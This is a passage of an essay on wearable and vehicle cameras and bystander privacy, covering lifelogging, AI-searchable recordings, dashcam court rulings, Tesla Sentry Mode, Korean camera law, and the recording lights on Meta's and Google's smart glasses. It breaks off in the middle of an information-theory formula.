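A few commentators blamed privacy concerns. In *Narrative's fall and Snapchat's new Spectacles show privacy still matters*, Kritsonis (2016) thought the sense of invasion other people might feel was probably part of the reason lifelogging never took off. Another reason he gave was that smartphones already capture slices of life easily enough.

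There is better evidence for weak demand. The makers cited money and technology, although a company might prefer not to mention complaints. The students in Indiana provide stronger evidence. They had worn a camera for days without meeting any hostility, and most had felt comfortable with it. Yet when Hoyle and colleagues asked how much they would like to buy and use one, the median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Unfriendly bystanders cannot explain that answer, though a more attractive product than the phone they wore on a red lanyard might have raised it somewhat.

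Narrative Clips sold so poorly that few people ever met someone wearing one, so the small number of angry confrontations does not show that the public would have accepted millions of them. Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) expected lifelogging devices to upset ideas of acceptable behaviour, as the Kodak had done, and to force a compromise between a right to privacy and a "right to remember". The products disappeared before anybody had to work out that compromise.

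The pictures they had taken did not disappear with them. Engadget's *'Lifelogging' startup Narrative isn't dead yet* (2016) reported that within weeks, six Narrative employees, including the founders, bought the company's assets with their own money. Their first aim was to preserve the customers' data on its servers. Customers presumably welcomed this, but the pictures also showed any strangers who had walked past the camera, and those strangers' images would now pass to a new company.

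### Search in place of sorting

Suppose someone wants the name of a woman they met at a party last month. With a Narrative Clip, they would have had to remember the date, go through up to 1,920 pictures and hope that one showed a name badge. An AI system can turn each picture into a written description and each conversation into text as the day goes on, and store them with the time and place. When the owner asks for the name, the system finds the few entries that match and answers from them. The owner never looks at the rest, so it makes little difference to them whether the store covers a day or ten years.

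TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* lists help this makes possible, such as checking whether there is milk in the fridge, reminding wearers to take their keys, and recalling the present a friend wanted or the name of someone they have met before. Lifelogging cameras lacked such everyday uses for healthy people. The SenseCam studies offer little evidence about these uses, however, because Mrs B improved by looking at her pictures repeatedly. Someone whose assistant supplies a name on request doesn't have to review any pictures, and may not need to remember the name.

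Lifelogs used to be hard to search, which protected bystanders without their knowing it. A stranger's face in one of 700,000 pictures was safe mostly because nobody would ever look for it. Search makes that picture as easy to find as any other. It also removes the evening review, which was tedious but was the one time a wearer might notice an embarrassing picture of someone else and delete it.

Small AI wearables apply the same method to sound. Limitless and Bee turn their owners' conversations into searchable text, while the Friend pendant listens so that it can send its owner messages about what is going on. People around the Indiana students had been reassured that sound was not being recorded. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature, photographs the user's own screen at short intervals so that the user can search for things seen earlier. Recall does not photograph passers-by as a wearable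 camera does, but it can capture other people's emails, photographs and video calls, and those people cannot tell whether the user's computer is keeping a copy.

### Meta's "super sensing" prototypes

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses that combine the two lines. The prototypes collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers can later ask Meta's AI what they saw or heard. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) summarise the report. If "every few seconds" means every five, the glasses would take 11,520 pictures in a 16-hour day, six times as many as a Narrative Clip. The SenseCam could take pictures that often in 2006, but its designers chose not to run it at that rate.

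Under one proposal, software would continuously extract information from the pictures and sound and upload it for the AI to search, and neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings. Supporters inside the company argue that this has fewer implications for privacy. There would be no photograph of a stranger to leak, but a line of text recording who was in a café, with whom and what they talked about may contain everything the stranger would have minded. Without the footage, neither the wearer nor a colleague could check whether the assistant had misreported what the colleague said in a meeting. MacRumors also reports that Meta was discussing whether to train its AI models on the data, and that a software update might bring the features to glasses people already own.

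Meta's current glasses have a small LED that lights up when they take photos or film. According to the report, executives have discussed leaving it off while super sensing runs. Ben (2026) writes in *„Super Sensing“*, an article on the German site ifun.de, that the light would mainly be for photos, videos and livestreams that the wearer makes deliberately. He doubts that people nearby could follow this distinction, since the glasses take in their surroundings in every case, but he also thinks the technology could greatly help people with impaired sight. MacRumors notes that the glasses now on sale already give no visible sign when the AI analyses what is in front of the wearer.

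In the same week, Meta announced that its second-generation glasses would switch off the camera if they detected tampering with the LED. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild who specialises in AI and information security, welcomed the change but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it seemed to conflict with the prototype. Meta replied that it does not comment on internal prototypes and that its glasses "need to be loved" by the people around the wearer as well. The plans may still change. It is also unclear whether Meta or the wearer would be liable for breaking the laws in several American states against recording conversations without consent.

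In October 2026 a user wrote on Reddit that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which were already on sale, were capturing conversations with other people although nobody had said "Hey Meta", the phrase that is supposed to activate them. Meta admitted this, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). A wearer discovered the recording, but the other people in those conversations had no comparable way to find out.

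## Why dashcams were accepted, and the limits courts set

A dashcam films the road ahead from behind the windscreen. It also records sound, and some models log the car's position. Because it runs throughout every drive, it films far more strangers than Google Glass did, and pedestrians and other drivers can rarely tell it is there. Yet dashcam owners never got a nickname like "Glasshole", and in some countries the cameras became ordinary equipment.

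### Proof after a crash

Reliable figures on dashcam adoption are scarce. The best are for South Korea, where people call the cameras "black boxes". *Motives and Concerns of Dashcam Video Sharing* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) cited a 2015 survey in which 60 percent of respondents used one. The survey came from the motoring site Top Rider, whose respondents may have been keener on car gadgets than the average driver. *Dashcam Witness* (Kim, Park and Lee, 2020) compared China, Korea and Russia because adoption was high in all three. Adoption was far lower in Germany, where the digital industry association Bitkom put sales at about 150,000 over three years (*Bundesgerichtshof lässt Dashcam-Aufzeichnungen als Beweismittel begrenzt zu*, 2018). Germany has more than 40 million cars, so those sales would have equipped fewer than one in 250.

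Drivers buy dashcams mainly for proof after a crash, when each driver blames the other and often nobody else saw what happened. Kim (2012) explained in *Security Issues and Trends in Automotive Black-box* that the cameras were spreading in Korean taxis, buses and private cars because they made it easier to decide who was liable and helped prevent accidents. Kim also warned that there were few legal rules for them, that they could invade people's privacy, and that someone could alter the footage. So these objections were known in Korea before most people there had a camera, and people still bought them.

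In a 2019 South Korean survey, more than 92 percent of respondents agreed that dashcams deter hit-and-run drivers from fleeing and help prevent traffic crime (Statista, *Positive views on automobile dashboard cameras in South Korea in 2019*). Slightly fewer agreed that the cameras stop others from taking advantage of a driver after an accident. The statements covered only benefits, so someone could agree with all of them and still dislike being filmed.

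Insurers and the police also have uses for the footage. Korea's police app Looking for a Witness, released in April 2015, received reports of 516,401 violations in 2016. In Germany, the insurance trade site experten.de expected in *Nach Urteil* (2018) that car insurers would start to use dashcam clips, and that the clips might let some customers keep their discount after an accident. Drivers who film the road are therefore collecting footage that officials may later ask for, which was hardly true of someone filming in a San Francisco bar.

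Drivers also film one another. *Motives and Concerns of Dashcam Video Sharing* surveyed 108 and then 373 people in Korea about sharing their clips to help watch over the city. The main motives were money, a sense of justice and "reciprocal altruism", which means helping a stranger in the expectation that strangers will do the same. People with stronger privacy concerns cared less about altruism and justice and more about money. Other drivers' cameras film a Korean driver without his consent, but any of them may record the clip that later clears him of blame. Almost nobody at Molotov's could expect Sarah Slocum's headset to help them in the same way. Pedestrians gain less from dashcams than drivers do, unless a car hits them.

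Dashcams were also accepted because people seldom watch the footage. An uneventful hour of traffic interests nobody, and finding a stranger in it takes work. *ViewMap*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, noted that people still searched for dashcam evidence by hand, with no guarantee of privacy. It proposed an automated service in which each video has a compact profile, and nearby cars exchange short-range radio signals so that the service can check which cameras were at the scene. An investigator could then search the profiles and reward the owner of a useful video without learning who the owner was. This would protect the camera's owner, but the people in the video would become easier to find, as they do when an AI system makes a lifelog searchable.

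### How loop recording works

A lifelogging camera keeps every picture that its wearer does not delete, but a dashcam with loop recording films continuously and, when its memory is full, records new video over the oldest. If a motion sensor, often called a G-sensor, detects a collision or very hard braking from a sudden change in speed, the camera locks the footage from around that moment so that new video doesn't overwrite it. On some models the driver can also lock a clip by pressing a button.

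Suppose a woman drives for an hour and another car hits hers after 40 minutes. Her dashcam saves the 60 seconds before the impact and the 30 seconds after it, which is 2.5 percent of the drive. It eventually records over the rest, as it does with the whole drive when there is no crash.

How soon the camera erases the other 58.5 minutes depends on how much footage its loop holds. A camera needs to hold only one minute of ordinary driving to save the minute before a crash. One with room for four hours would still have the entire drive when the woman got home, and she could copy any part of it to her computer. Both cameras use loop recording, and a pedestrian could not tell them apart.

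The trigger that makes a dashcam save a clip matters as much as the loop that overwrites old footage. A pothole can set off a sensitive sensor, but this does little harm to bystanders. The save button is a bigger weakness because the driver can use it to keep a clip of anyone. German legal writers have argued that other road users remain under constant pressure of surveillance as long as the driver can save and view recordings at will.

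### A collision in Magdeburg

German courts had to decide whether a camera without these safeguards was legal. On 11 September 2014, two cars turned left side by side in Magdeburg and scraped against each other. Each driver said the other had left his lane. One driver's passenger could not say exactly where their car had been, and an expert found both accounts technically possible. With no proof either way, the local court split the €2,740.44 in damage in half. That driver had a dashcam video of the collision, but neither the local court nor the appeal court would look at it.

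The case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which decided two separate questions in *Urteil VI ZR 233/17* (2018). It first held that the filming was unlawful. The camera regularly recorded for about four hours without any particular reason, and the 40-second clip came from a longer recording. German law allowed such filming only as far as the driver needed it for a legitimate purpose, and he did not need four hours of traffic to prove what had happened in a few seconds. A camera could instead store short clips only when something happened, a technical point for which the judges cited a 2016 decision by Austria's highest administrative court.

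The judges were also concerned about widespread dashcam use. Each recording shows where and when a person was, how they were travelling, and perhaps who was with them and what state they were in. Combining footage from many cars and adding face recognition could produce a record of individual people's movements. The judges said that a driver's interests could outweigh those of the people filmed only if the camera had built-in protections, such as recording only on a collision or hard braking, blurring images of people, and automatically deleting footage without the driver being able to prevent it. They did not decide which of these would be enough.

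That left room for very different readings. On the same day, Thuringia's state data protection authority announced in *Jetzt ist es amtlich* (TLfDI, 2018) that the court had confirmed dashcams to be unlawful. The legal blog post *Dashcams* (Verfassungsblog, 2018) concluded that their legality depends on the device, which is closer to what the judges wrote. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, welcomed the use of dashcam evidence but thought drivers still faced legal uncertainty. The judges had also applied the old German data protection act, ten days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect.

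The driver could not avoid the act by calling his filming a private matter, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Ryneš* (2014) that a camera covering public space goes beyond purely personal activity. The law firm Noerr has since argued, in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, that a ruling about a fixed camera on a house does not suit cameras that people carry.

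### Why an unlawful video could still be evidence

The judges found the recording unlawful but still ordered the court in Magdeburg to watch it, because whether someone may make a recording and whether a judge may watch it are different legal questions. The first question concerned four hours of filming and everyone who had passed the car, while the second concerned only 40 seconds and mainly one person, the other driver.

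German civil procedure has no general rule that excludes unlawfully obtained evidence. Courts normally have to consider the evidence the parties offer, and they exclude it only if using it would harm the other side's rights too much. Wanting proof is not enough to justify using an unlawful recording, so the judges looked for a further justification.

They found several reasons. The other driver had chosen to drive on a public road, where anyone could watch him. Crashes happen so fast that witnesses, if there are any, tend to be unreliable, and experts often lack firm facts to work from. The footage could also help the other driver. Since 1909, German law has required people involved in a crash to let others establish who they are and what part they played, and a short clip of the crash and the number plate added little to that burden.

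German courts would have treated secretly recorded speech differently. They had refused to use evidence from people who secretly listened in on telephone calls, because speakers have a right to choose who hears them. The Bundesgerichtshof considered filming a collision on a public street a much smaller intrusion, and noted that the criminal code protects the spoken word more strongly than data protection law protects a driver's data.

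In 2017, a court in Rottweil had warned that if the mere possibility of needing proof outweighed other people's rights, everyone would soon carry a camera and film everybody else without cause, in case they ever wanted to claim damages. The federal judges admitted that using the video in court could encourage people to buy dashcams, but said that regulators, who can impose fines and order changes, should deal with unlawful filming, rather than judges in a dispute over car damage.

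That answer works only if regulators can find those drivers. Pedestrians cannot see how long a dashcam keeps its footage, so most would have nothing specific to complain about. A regulator will probably hear of a camera like the one in Magdeburg only after its owner has shown someone the video.

### A stricter test in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court was stricter in case 6B_1188/2018, decided on 26 September 2019. A court in the canton of Zurich had convicted a woman of traffic offences, and the decisive evidence came from another road user's dashcam. Nobody disputed that the recording had broken Swiss data protection law (Leu and Stückelberger, 2020). The judges reasoned that other drivers could not readily notice a dashcam, so filming with one was secret processing of personal data (Heimgartner, 2019).

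According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the court's test allows a criminal court to use a private person's unlawful recording only if the authorities could have obtained it lawfully themselves and the public interest in the truth outweighs the interest of the accused. The judges required a serious offence to meet the second condition. The woman's offences were not serious enough, so the court excluded the video.

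Much of the difference from Germany comes from who wanted to use the recording. In Magdeburg, a driver needed his video to prove his claim for repair costs against the person he blamed. In Zurich, the state wanted to use a private person's footage to punish someone. If any driver's footage could lead to a conviction, every dashcam owner would in effect be helping to police the roads. The Korean police app invites people to do that, so the same use can count in favour of dashcams in one country and against them in another.

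### Sentry Mode: filming from a parked car

A parked car can film the same front door all night, while a moving car films each pedestrian for only a few seconds. Tesla's Sentry Mode, meant to protect parked cars against theft and vandalism, uses four exterior cameras. Once the owner switched it on, the original version continuously filmed everything around the car and kept an hour of footage at a time, according to the Dutch data protection authority's statement in PONT Data&Privacy's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023).

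The authority opened an investigation. Katja Mur, a board member, told the Belgian magazine Computable that Teslas had filmed passers-by without their knowledge and that owners could watch the recordings afterwards. She said an owner who parked in front of someone's window could see what the people inside were doing. According to Gizmodo, she also told Reuters that if every car did this, nobody could go anywhere in public without being watched.

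Tesla changed the system while the investigation was under way:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Continuous once Sentry Mode is on | Off until the owner enables it |
| Footage kept | One hour | Ten minutes at most |
| What sets it off | Anything suspicious that the cameras detect near the car | Someone touching the car |
| First response | The car films | The owner gets an alert on their phone |
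| Signal to passers-by | Many did not know that the car was filming | The headlights flash when recording starts |

Tesla shortened the loop of footage its security cameras store (DataEthics, *Tesla Makes Camera Settings More Privacy-Friendly*) and narrowed the trigger for recording (TipRanks, *Watchdog decides against fine after Tesla makes changes to security cameras*), much as the German judges had suggested for dashcams. TipRanks also describes a new alert, and Gizmodo mentions flashing headlights, which are a clearer signal than any dashcam gives, although a passer-by has to know what they mean.

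On 22 February 2023 the Dutch authority announced that it would not fine Tesla. It had also concluded that the cars' owners, not Tesla, were legally responsible for the recordings (IAPP's *Investigation by Netherlands DPA prompts changes to Tesla security cameras* (2023)). Tesla tells owners the same on its website and says that Sentry Mode footage stays in the car and is not sent to the company, as the Mozilla Foundation noted in its review of Tesla's privacy practices.

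So legal responsibility fell on owners who had probably never thought about data protection, rather than on the company that chose the settings for every car. In this case, pressure worked best on Tesla, which changed the cameras by software update. A regulator who went after individual owners would have had to find them one by one. A German consumer organisation also went after the company, suing Tesla for not telling buyers that they could break the law by using Sentry Mode. In April 2023 Tesla agreed to warn them (IAPP's *Tesla to warn of security camera risks in Germany* (2023)).

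### South Korea's rule for moving cameras

Since September 2023, South Korea has had a rule specifically for moving cameras, Article 25-2 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023). It covers devices that a person can wear or carry, or that can be mounted on something that moves. The *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), as amended in 2023, lists eyeglasses, watches, phones, digital cameras, vehicles and drones as examples.

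Anyone who uses such a device for work may film identifiable people in public places if they have a general legal ground for handling personal data, such as consent. They may also film people who do not object after the filming has been made clear to them, provided that it stays within reasonable limits and is unlikely to infringe their rights unduly. The operator must signal the filming by light, sound, a sign, a written notice or an announcement. Drone operators may post a notice on the regulator's website instead, because people on the ground could not read a sign on a drone. Nobody, at work or otherwise, may use these devices to film people in places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms, except in an emergency such as a rescue.

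Lawmakers wanted to make filming easier as well as to restrict it. Before the change, a company testing a delivery robot had to get consent from everyone on the pavement or show a legitimate interest in filming them. Chambers' *Second Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act* describes the new article as relief from that difficulty, but doubts whether people who don't want to be filmed can make their refusal known. A passer-by may read the sign on a robot in time, but unless its makers have programmed it to understand her objection, it will go on filming. If silence counts as acceptance, many people will be treated as having accepted only because they had no way to object.

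In October 2024 Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission published a guide to the new article. *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024), by the law firm Yulchon, lists autonomous vehicles, robots, drones and body cameras as the devices concerned. Autonomous cars must show on the front and both sides that they are filming and who is doing it, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. Before companies use footage of strangers to train AI, they must in principle make the people unrecognisable, for instance by blurring their faces. Developers of self-driving cars who need the original footage can apply for an exemption under a supervised trial scheme, provided they follow the regulator's safety measures.

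The article covers only filming for work, which leaves a large gap. A courier wearing camera glasses on her round would have to tell people that she is filming. As the article is worded, she would not have to if she wore them on a Sunday walk, and neither would a private driver with a dashcam. Korea therefore has detailed notice rules for the few robots on its pavements but requires no sign for the cameras in most of its private cars.

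### Where the comparison with worn cameras fails

Dashcams weaken the idea that people will accept a camera only if it signals when it is recording. Most dashcams give no signal, and Swiss judges classed them as secret. But people in Korea know that the car in front of them probably has a camera, and what it is for. Camera glasses have no single well-known purpose. Their wearer may be translating a menu, filming a friend or filming a stranger, and a bystander who knows how common the glasses are still cannot tell which.

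A dashcam also stays on the road, where drivers already carry number plates so that others can identify them, and where they expect other people to watch how they drive. In Nissenbaum's terms, a crash video sent to an insurer or a judge largely follows norms that road users already know. Glasses go wherever their wearer goes, from the street to a doctor's waiting room to a friend's kitchen, and each place has its own norms.

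Sound matters even more, given the weight German judges attach to the spoken word. A dashcam's microphone picks up little of what people say on the pavement, but it picks up everyone inside the car, so a taxi passenger on the phone is in much the same position as Anna in the café. A worn assistant that transcribes nearby speech puts everyone within earshot in that position. The court's reasons for watching the Magdeburg video would do little to help the assistant's owner.

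Loop recording is the safeguard designers would most like to borrow, but it needs a trigger. A crash is sudden and measurable, so a sensor can detect it at the moment the footage becomes valuable. A worn camera that records falls or assaults could work the same way and delete everything else. An assistant that is supposed to remember its owner's life cannot, because nobody knows on the day which remark or face the owner will ask about in six months. If it kept only 2.5 percent of each hour, it would usually have deleted the answer.

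## Recording lights and other ways to tell bystanders

Camera glasses have a recording indicator, which is a light, sound or message that tells bystanders a device is recording. It is usually a small light on the front of the frame. Makers add one because they can't count on bystanders knowing what the glasses are for. People do know what dashcams are for, which is why drivers can record pedestrians without telling them, as most do.

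### From the camera to the bystander

Suppose a man on a train starts filming through his glasses, and the woman opposite would rather he didn't. A recording light helps her only if it comes on whenever the camera runs, she notices it, she knows what it means, and she can do something about the filming.

Whether the light comes on depends on the manufacturer and the wearer. Google Glass lit up for messages as well as filming. Meta's newer glasses light up only for photos and videos that the wearer saves or streams, not when the AI assistant uses the camera. Some wearers cover the light or pay someone to disable it.

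Bystanders can easily miss a recording light. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues tested the lights beside laptop webcams. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the light while working on the computer, and very few noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of the computer. A light on a stranger's glasses is farther away and often in daylight. Wang and colleagues point out that it also doesn't alert people who are distracted, facing away or unable to see well. European regulators warn that people could mistake a white light for a reflection, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

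A shutter sound can alert people who aren't looking at the camera. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made one even when silenced, to deter people from secretly taking sexual pictures of strangers. Japanese phone companies adopted the noise voluntarily, and in South Korea it is an industry standard. But software produces the noise, so people can avoid it by using a silent camera app. Meta's glasses also make a shutter sound, but it is meant for the wearer. According to iPhone in Canada's *Meta's AI glasses will now disable the camera if you tamper* (2026), the company considers it impractical to make the sound audible from a distance and argues that people already know recording lights from laptops and older video cameras.

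A phone held up at arm's length needs no explanation, but the woman on the train must already know what a white dot on a pair of glasses means. Even if she does, she still needs a way to respond. In KSL's article *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, Juston Payne, who manages products at Google, said that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what they are supposed to do. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, explained in the same article that someone might not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, or might not want to confront their boss. The woman on the train can at least change seats, which a patient in a hospital bed can't do.

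### What bystanders want and what wearers will give

Wang and colleagues asked both wearers and bystanders about these problems. Of the 232 wearers in their Chinese survey, fewer than a quarter had ever used camera glasses, and the rest were potential buyers. These wearers and the 293 bystanders rated the same six situations: making a travel video on a street with companions, shopping in a mall among strangers, taking notes in a meeting with colleagues, visiting a hospital among strangers, attending a party with friends, and working out in a gym among strangers.

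Wearers thought recording was reasonable in all six situations, with average ratings from 4.17 in the gym to 5.92 on the street on a scale from 1 to 7. Bystanders were more concerned about privacy overall, averaging 5.07 against the wearers' 4.59, and were most concerned in the gym and the hospital. The two groups disagreed most about the party, by 0.79 points, perhaps because wearers assume that friends don't mind.

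Depending on the situation, 52 to 80 percent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent would ask the wearer to stop. At most 13 percent would complain to an authority. In the meeting, 35 percent would accept the recording, compared with 10 to 15 percent elsewhere, perhaps because it is awkward to object to a colleague.

The team also asked about five kinds of information (the recording's purpose, its content, who would receive it, how long the wearer would keep it, and whether AI would analyse it) and five protections (advance notice, blurred faces, no uploading, automatic deletion and prior consent). Across all six situations, the two groups differed significantly only on sharing and prior consent. The gaps were widest in the gym: 1.04 points on sharing, 0.98 on content and 0.81 on consent. Since these gaps are about a point on a seven-point scale, many wearers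 were willing to give bystanders much of what they wanted.

Neither group thought much of recording lights:

| Percent of each group | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a recording light sufficient | 41.3 | 35.3 |
| Say it is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| Say it disappears in bright surroundings | 38.6 | 34.1 |
| Say it means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5 | 43.5 |
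| Say a wearer can deliberately cover it | 41.3 | 30.6 |
| Would add a sound | 71.7 | 58.6 |
| Would add a stronger visual signal | 60.8 | 47.4 |
| Would add an alert on bystanders' phones | 41.3 | 24.6 |
| Would have the wearer say so aloud | 34.5 | 59.7 |

Wearers and bystanders disagreed more about what to add. Wearers liked the idea of telling people that they were recording, which costs nothing and lets the wearer decide whether to do it. Bystanders preferred signals that do not depend on the wearer choosing to tell them.

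Before answering, all participants saw photographs of where the light is and an explanation of what it signals. Bystanders on the street don't get this explanation, so the light probably works less well there than these answers suggest. Wang and colleagues recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups and brand communities. More than 80 percent of the participants had a degree, and all lived in mainland China. Wang and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to Western countries.

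### Twelve techniques, four trade-offs

To find out whether better technology could close the gaps, the team then interviewed ten pairs of people for about two hours each. One member of each pair was a researcher or designer of human-computer interaction, and the other was a regular user of camera glasses. Both rated twelve protective techniques from 1 to 7 on privacy, convenience, trust and social acceptability, then discussed their ratings and chose techniques for different kinds of places. The twelve techniques fall into four groups, and each group had its own trade-off:

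| Approach | Techniques | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses signal that they are recording | Coloured ring of lights; shutter sounds and announcements; display on the front; message to nearby phones | Signals strong enough to notice also disrupt the situation |
| Bystanders state their wishes | Hand gestures; markers on clothing; phone that broadcasts a preference; permission requests by phone | Bystanders gain control but have to do the work |
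| The glasses protect people automatically | Blurred faces; camera that switches off in sensitive places | Wearers lose control over their own device |
| Platforms trace misuse afterwards | Watermark with device and time; notice to people whose faces appear in uploads | Tracing misuse means giving up more personal data |

The pairs had practical objections to nearly every option. One user called the announcements awkward because a loud voice would interrupt the photograph, and another said a front display would look so bad that they wouldn't buy the glasses. A third asked, "I know, but can I stop it?" and doubted the point of any signal.

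The users rated permission requests 5.8 for privacy but 2.6 for convenience. One user pointed out that a wearer at a tourist site might have to ask 100 people and would miss the moment. Gestures and markers offended some participants because these methods make the people being filmed responsible for preventing the filming. Notifying people when their faces are uploaded would require them to register their faces first, and one researcher called the resulting collection "an extremely dangerous dataset".

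Automatic protection scored best. Researchers gave the camera that switches off in sensitive places 6.8 for privacy, and users gave it 6.0. But automatic protection is hard to build. GPS cannot distinguish one floor of a building from another, blurring faces during filming would drain the battery, and software cannot always identify whom the wearer means to film. Some participants also thought mandatory restrictions would severely limit the product.

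Researchers and users disagreed most clearly about lights. Users rated the ring of lights 5.7 for privacy, while researchers rated it 3.9. Still, 80 percent of both groups chose it for public places, mainly because nothing else seemed practical in a crowd. No users chose gestures for public places. For offices and similar places, half the researchers chose sounds. For gyms and changing rooms, 60 to 70 percent of participants wanted the camera to switch off automatically.

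Wang and colleagues therefore propose glasses that recognise where they are and adjust their privacy protections to the place. In a park they would show a light and perhaps blur faces, in a meeting they would follow preferences that colleagues had set beforehand, and in a changing room they would stop recording. This is only a design, and to recognise a changing room the glasses would have to monitor their surroundings, which is part of what worries bystanders. The ratings came from 20 mostly young people who looked at descriptions and pictures, and pairs may have drifted towards agreement. The ratings help show what people objected to, but they are much less useful for predicting what people would put up with in daily life.

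### The contest over Meta's light

Meta has put more effort into the recording light as its glasses have spread. The light measured 0.9 millimetres on the Ray-Ban Stories, Meta's first model. On the Ray-Ban Meta glasses that followed, it measures 2 millimetres and blinks, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025). If those are diameters, the new light has almost five times the area. The company also designed the camera not to work while something covers the light.

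Some owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses wanted to use the camera without the light. In October 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist called Bong Kim would disable the light for $60. According to SmarterArticles, he changed the hardware rather than covering the light, so the safeguard against taping over it didn't help, and the glasses otherwise worked normally.

Meta's existing protection worked when a finger or a piece of tape covered the recording light, but not when someone had altered or destroyed the light, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks camera on AI glasses if LED light is destroyed*. In July 2026 Meta announced a mandatory software update to close this gap. If the glasses detect physical tampering with the light, they permanently disable the camera (Quartz, 2026). An owner who breaks the light by accident presumably also loses the camera.

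Wearers could still use an easier trick, which was to start filming with the light uncovered and then cover it. The glasses checked for a blocked light only before the recording began. Meta had suggested otherwise in *Bystander Privacy* in 2025, where it wrote that covering the light during active capture would disable capture. Bell (2026) reported on 27 August, in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*, that a second update stops the recording if the wearer covers the light partway through.

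Meta is also pursuing people who sell modifications. It removes their advertisements and marketplace listings, bans their accounts and takes legal action, according to HotHardware's *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings*. In CBS News's *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*, the company said that firms offering such services had shut down because the camera now switches itself off. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from Meta, and a skilled owner can modify a pair at home without a shop. A researcher in one of Wang and colleagues' interviews, held before these updates, claimed that two millimetres of tape would block the light without the software detecting it, though nobody in that interview tested this.

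Even if the updates work perfectly, they only ensure that the light comes on when it is supposed to. The woman on the train could still miss it or take it for a reflection. Outlook Business' *Meta AI glasses update targets covert recording* reported that Meta launched an awareness campaign in August to explain the light. This is the only one of Meta's measures that helps people understand it. The updates also don't affect glasses from other manufacturers or the times when Meta itself keeps the light off.

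### Google's glasses and signals beyond the light

Google's new camera glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, and the company announced their safeguards a month earlier. In Google's research, bystanders said that they worried about secret filming and that a sign of recording would help them most. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) therefore presented a recording light, as well as protections for images that the wearer sends to Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

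The light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, and sensors are meant to stop the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. Google also bans apps that change how the light behaves and advertisements for products that hide or disable it. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission or in sensitive places, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, cautions that tamper detection and face redaction are still design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. The terms of service are harder to rely on because Google will seldom know whether a wearer asked permission.

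When a wearer asks Gemini about something in view, the glasses are supposed to redact the faces of people nearby before Gemini processes the picture. Google says it does not use these pictures to train AI or target advertising. KSL notes that the redaction does not apply to photos and videos that wearers save. Meta's protections also depend on how a picture is used. According to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*, Meta blurs faces and number plates in pictures that its AI uses to answer questions, and shows the light for pictures that go into the wearer's gallery. Strangers are therefore not blurred in saved videos, and no light tells them when the glasses take a picture for Meta's AI.

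Blurring dates back to at least 2014, when *Negative FaceBlurring* described a way to protect unknown bystanders in lifelogging pictures from Google Glass, tested on about 9,000 images. Blurring protects people even if they notice nothing, but they also cannot tell that it has happened. One researcher in Wang and colleagues' interviews said people would still feel uncomfortable because they would not know about the processing. Blurring a face also leaves clothes, companions and surroundings visible, and does not disguise voices.

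Bystanders can also use their own phones to detect camera glasses. Nearby Glasses, a free app written by Yves Jeanrenaud, a sociology professor and hobby programmer, warns people when a pair is close. Bluetooth devices broadcast a number that identifies their manufacturer, and the app looks for the numbers of companies that make such glasses. *New App Detects the Radio Fingerprint of Smart Glasses* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a range of about 10 to 15 metres outdoors and 3 to 10 metres in a crowd indoors. The app can mistake a Meta virtual reality headset for glasses. It also gives the same warning whether the wearer is filming or listening to music, because it detects only that the glasses are nearby.

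Google has also looked into phone alerts, but Payne said it was difficult to make them useful without flooding people with notifications. He also said a wearer might get around a location-based camera shutoff by putting their phone in airplane mode. Izadi suggested that glasses like Google's could warn visually impaired wearers, who may not see a recording light, that someone nearby is recording. These people would have to buy camera glasses to get that warning.

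Bystanders could also use technology to avoid being filmed. Wang and colleagues describe both FacePET, a device that uses infrared lights to blind cameras, and systems that let a phone broadcast its owner's wish not to be filmed. FacePET works even if the person wearing the camera objects, but few people will carry special equipment in case they meet a camera. Broadcasting a wish takes less effort, but manufacturers can ignore it unless a law or an industry standard binds them.

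### When the camera runs all day

In *Bystander Privacy*, Meta justified keeping the light off while its AI looks at something by arguing that people get used to any signal they see all the time. If the light blinked during every exchange with the assistant, they might stop noticing it when somebody was filming them. Meta offered no experiment to support this, but it is plausible, and the problem would be worse for a device that is always on.

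A light also loses value for a reason that has nothing to do with attention. Information theory measures how much a signal tells someone in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a bystander knows that a device records for a fraction *p* of the time, and that the light is always right. At a random moment, the state of the light then carries on average

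−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

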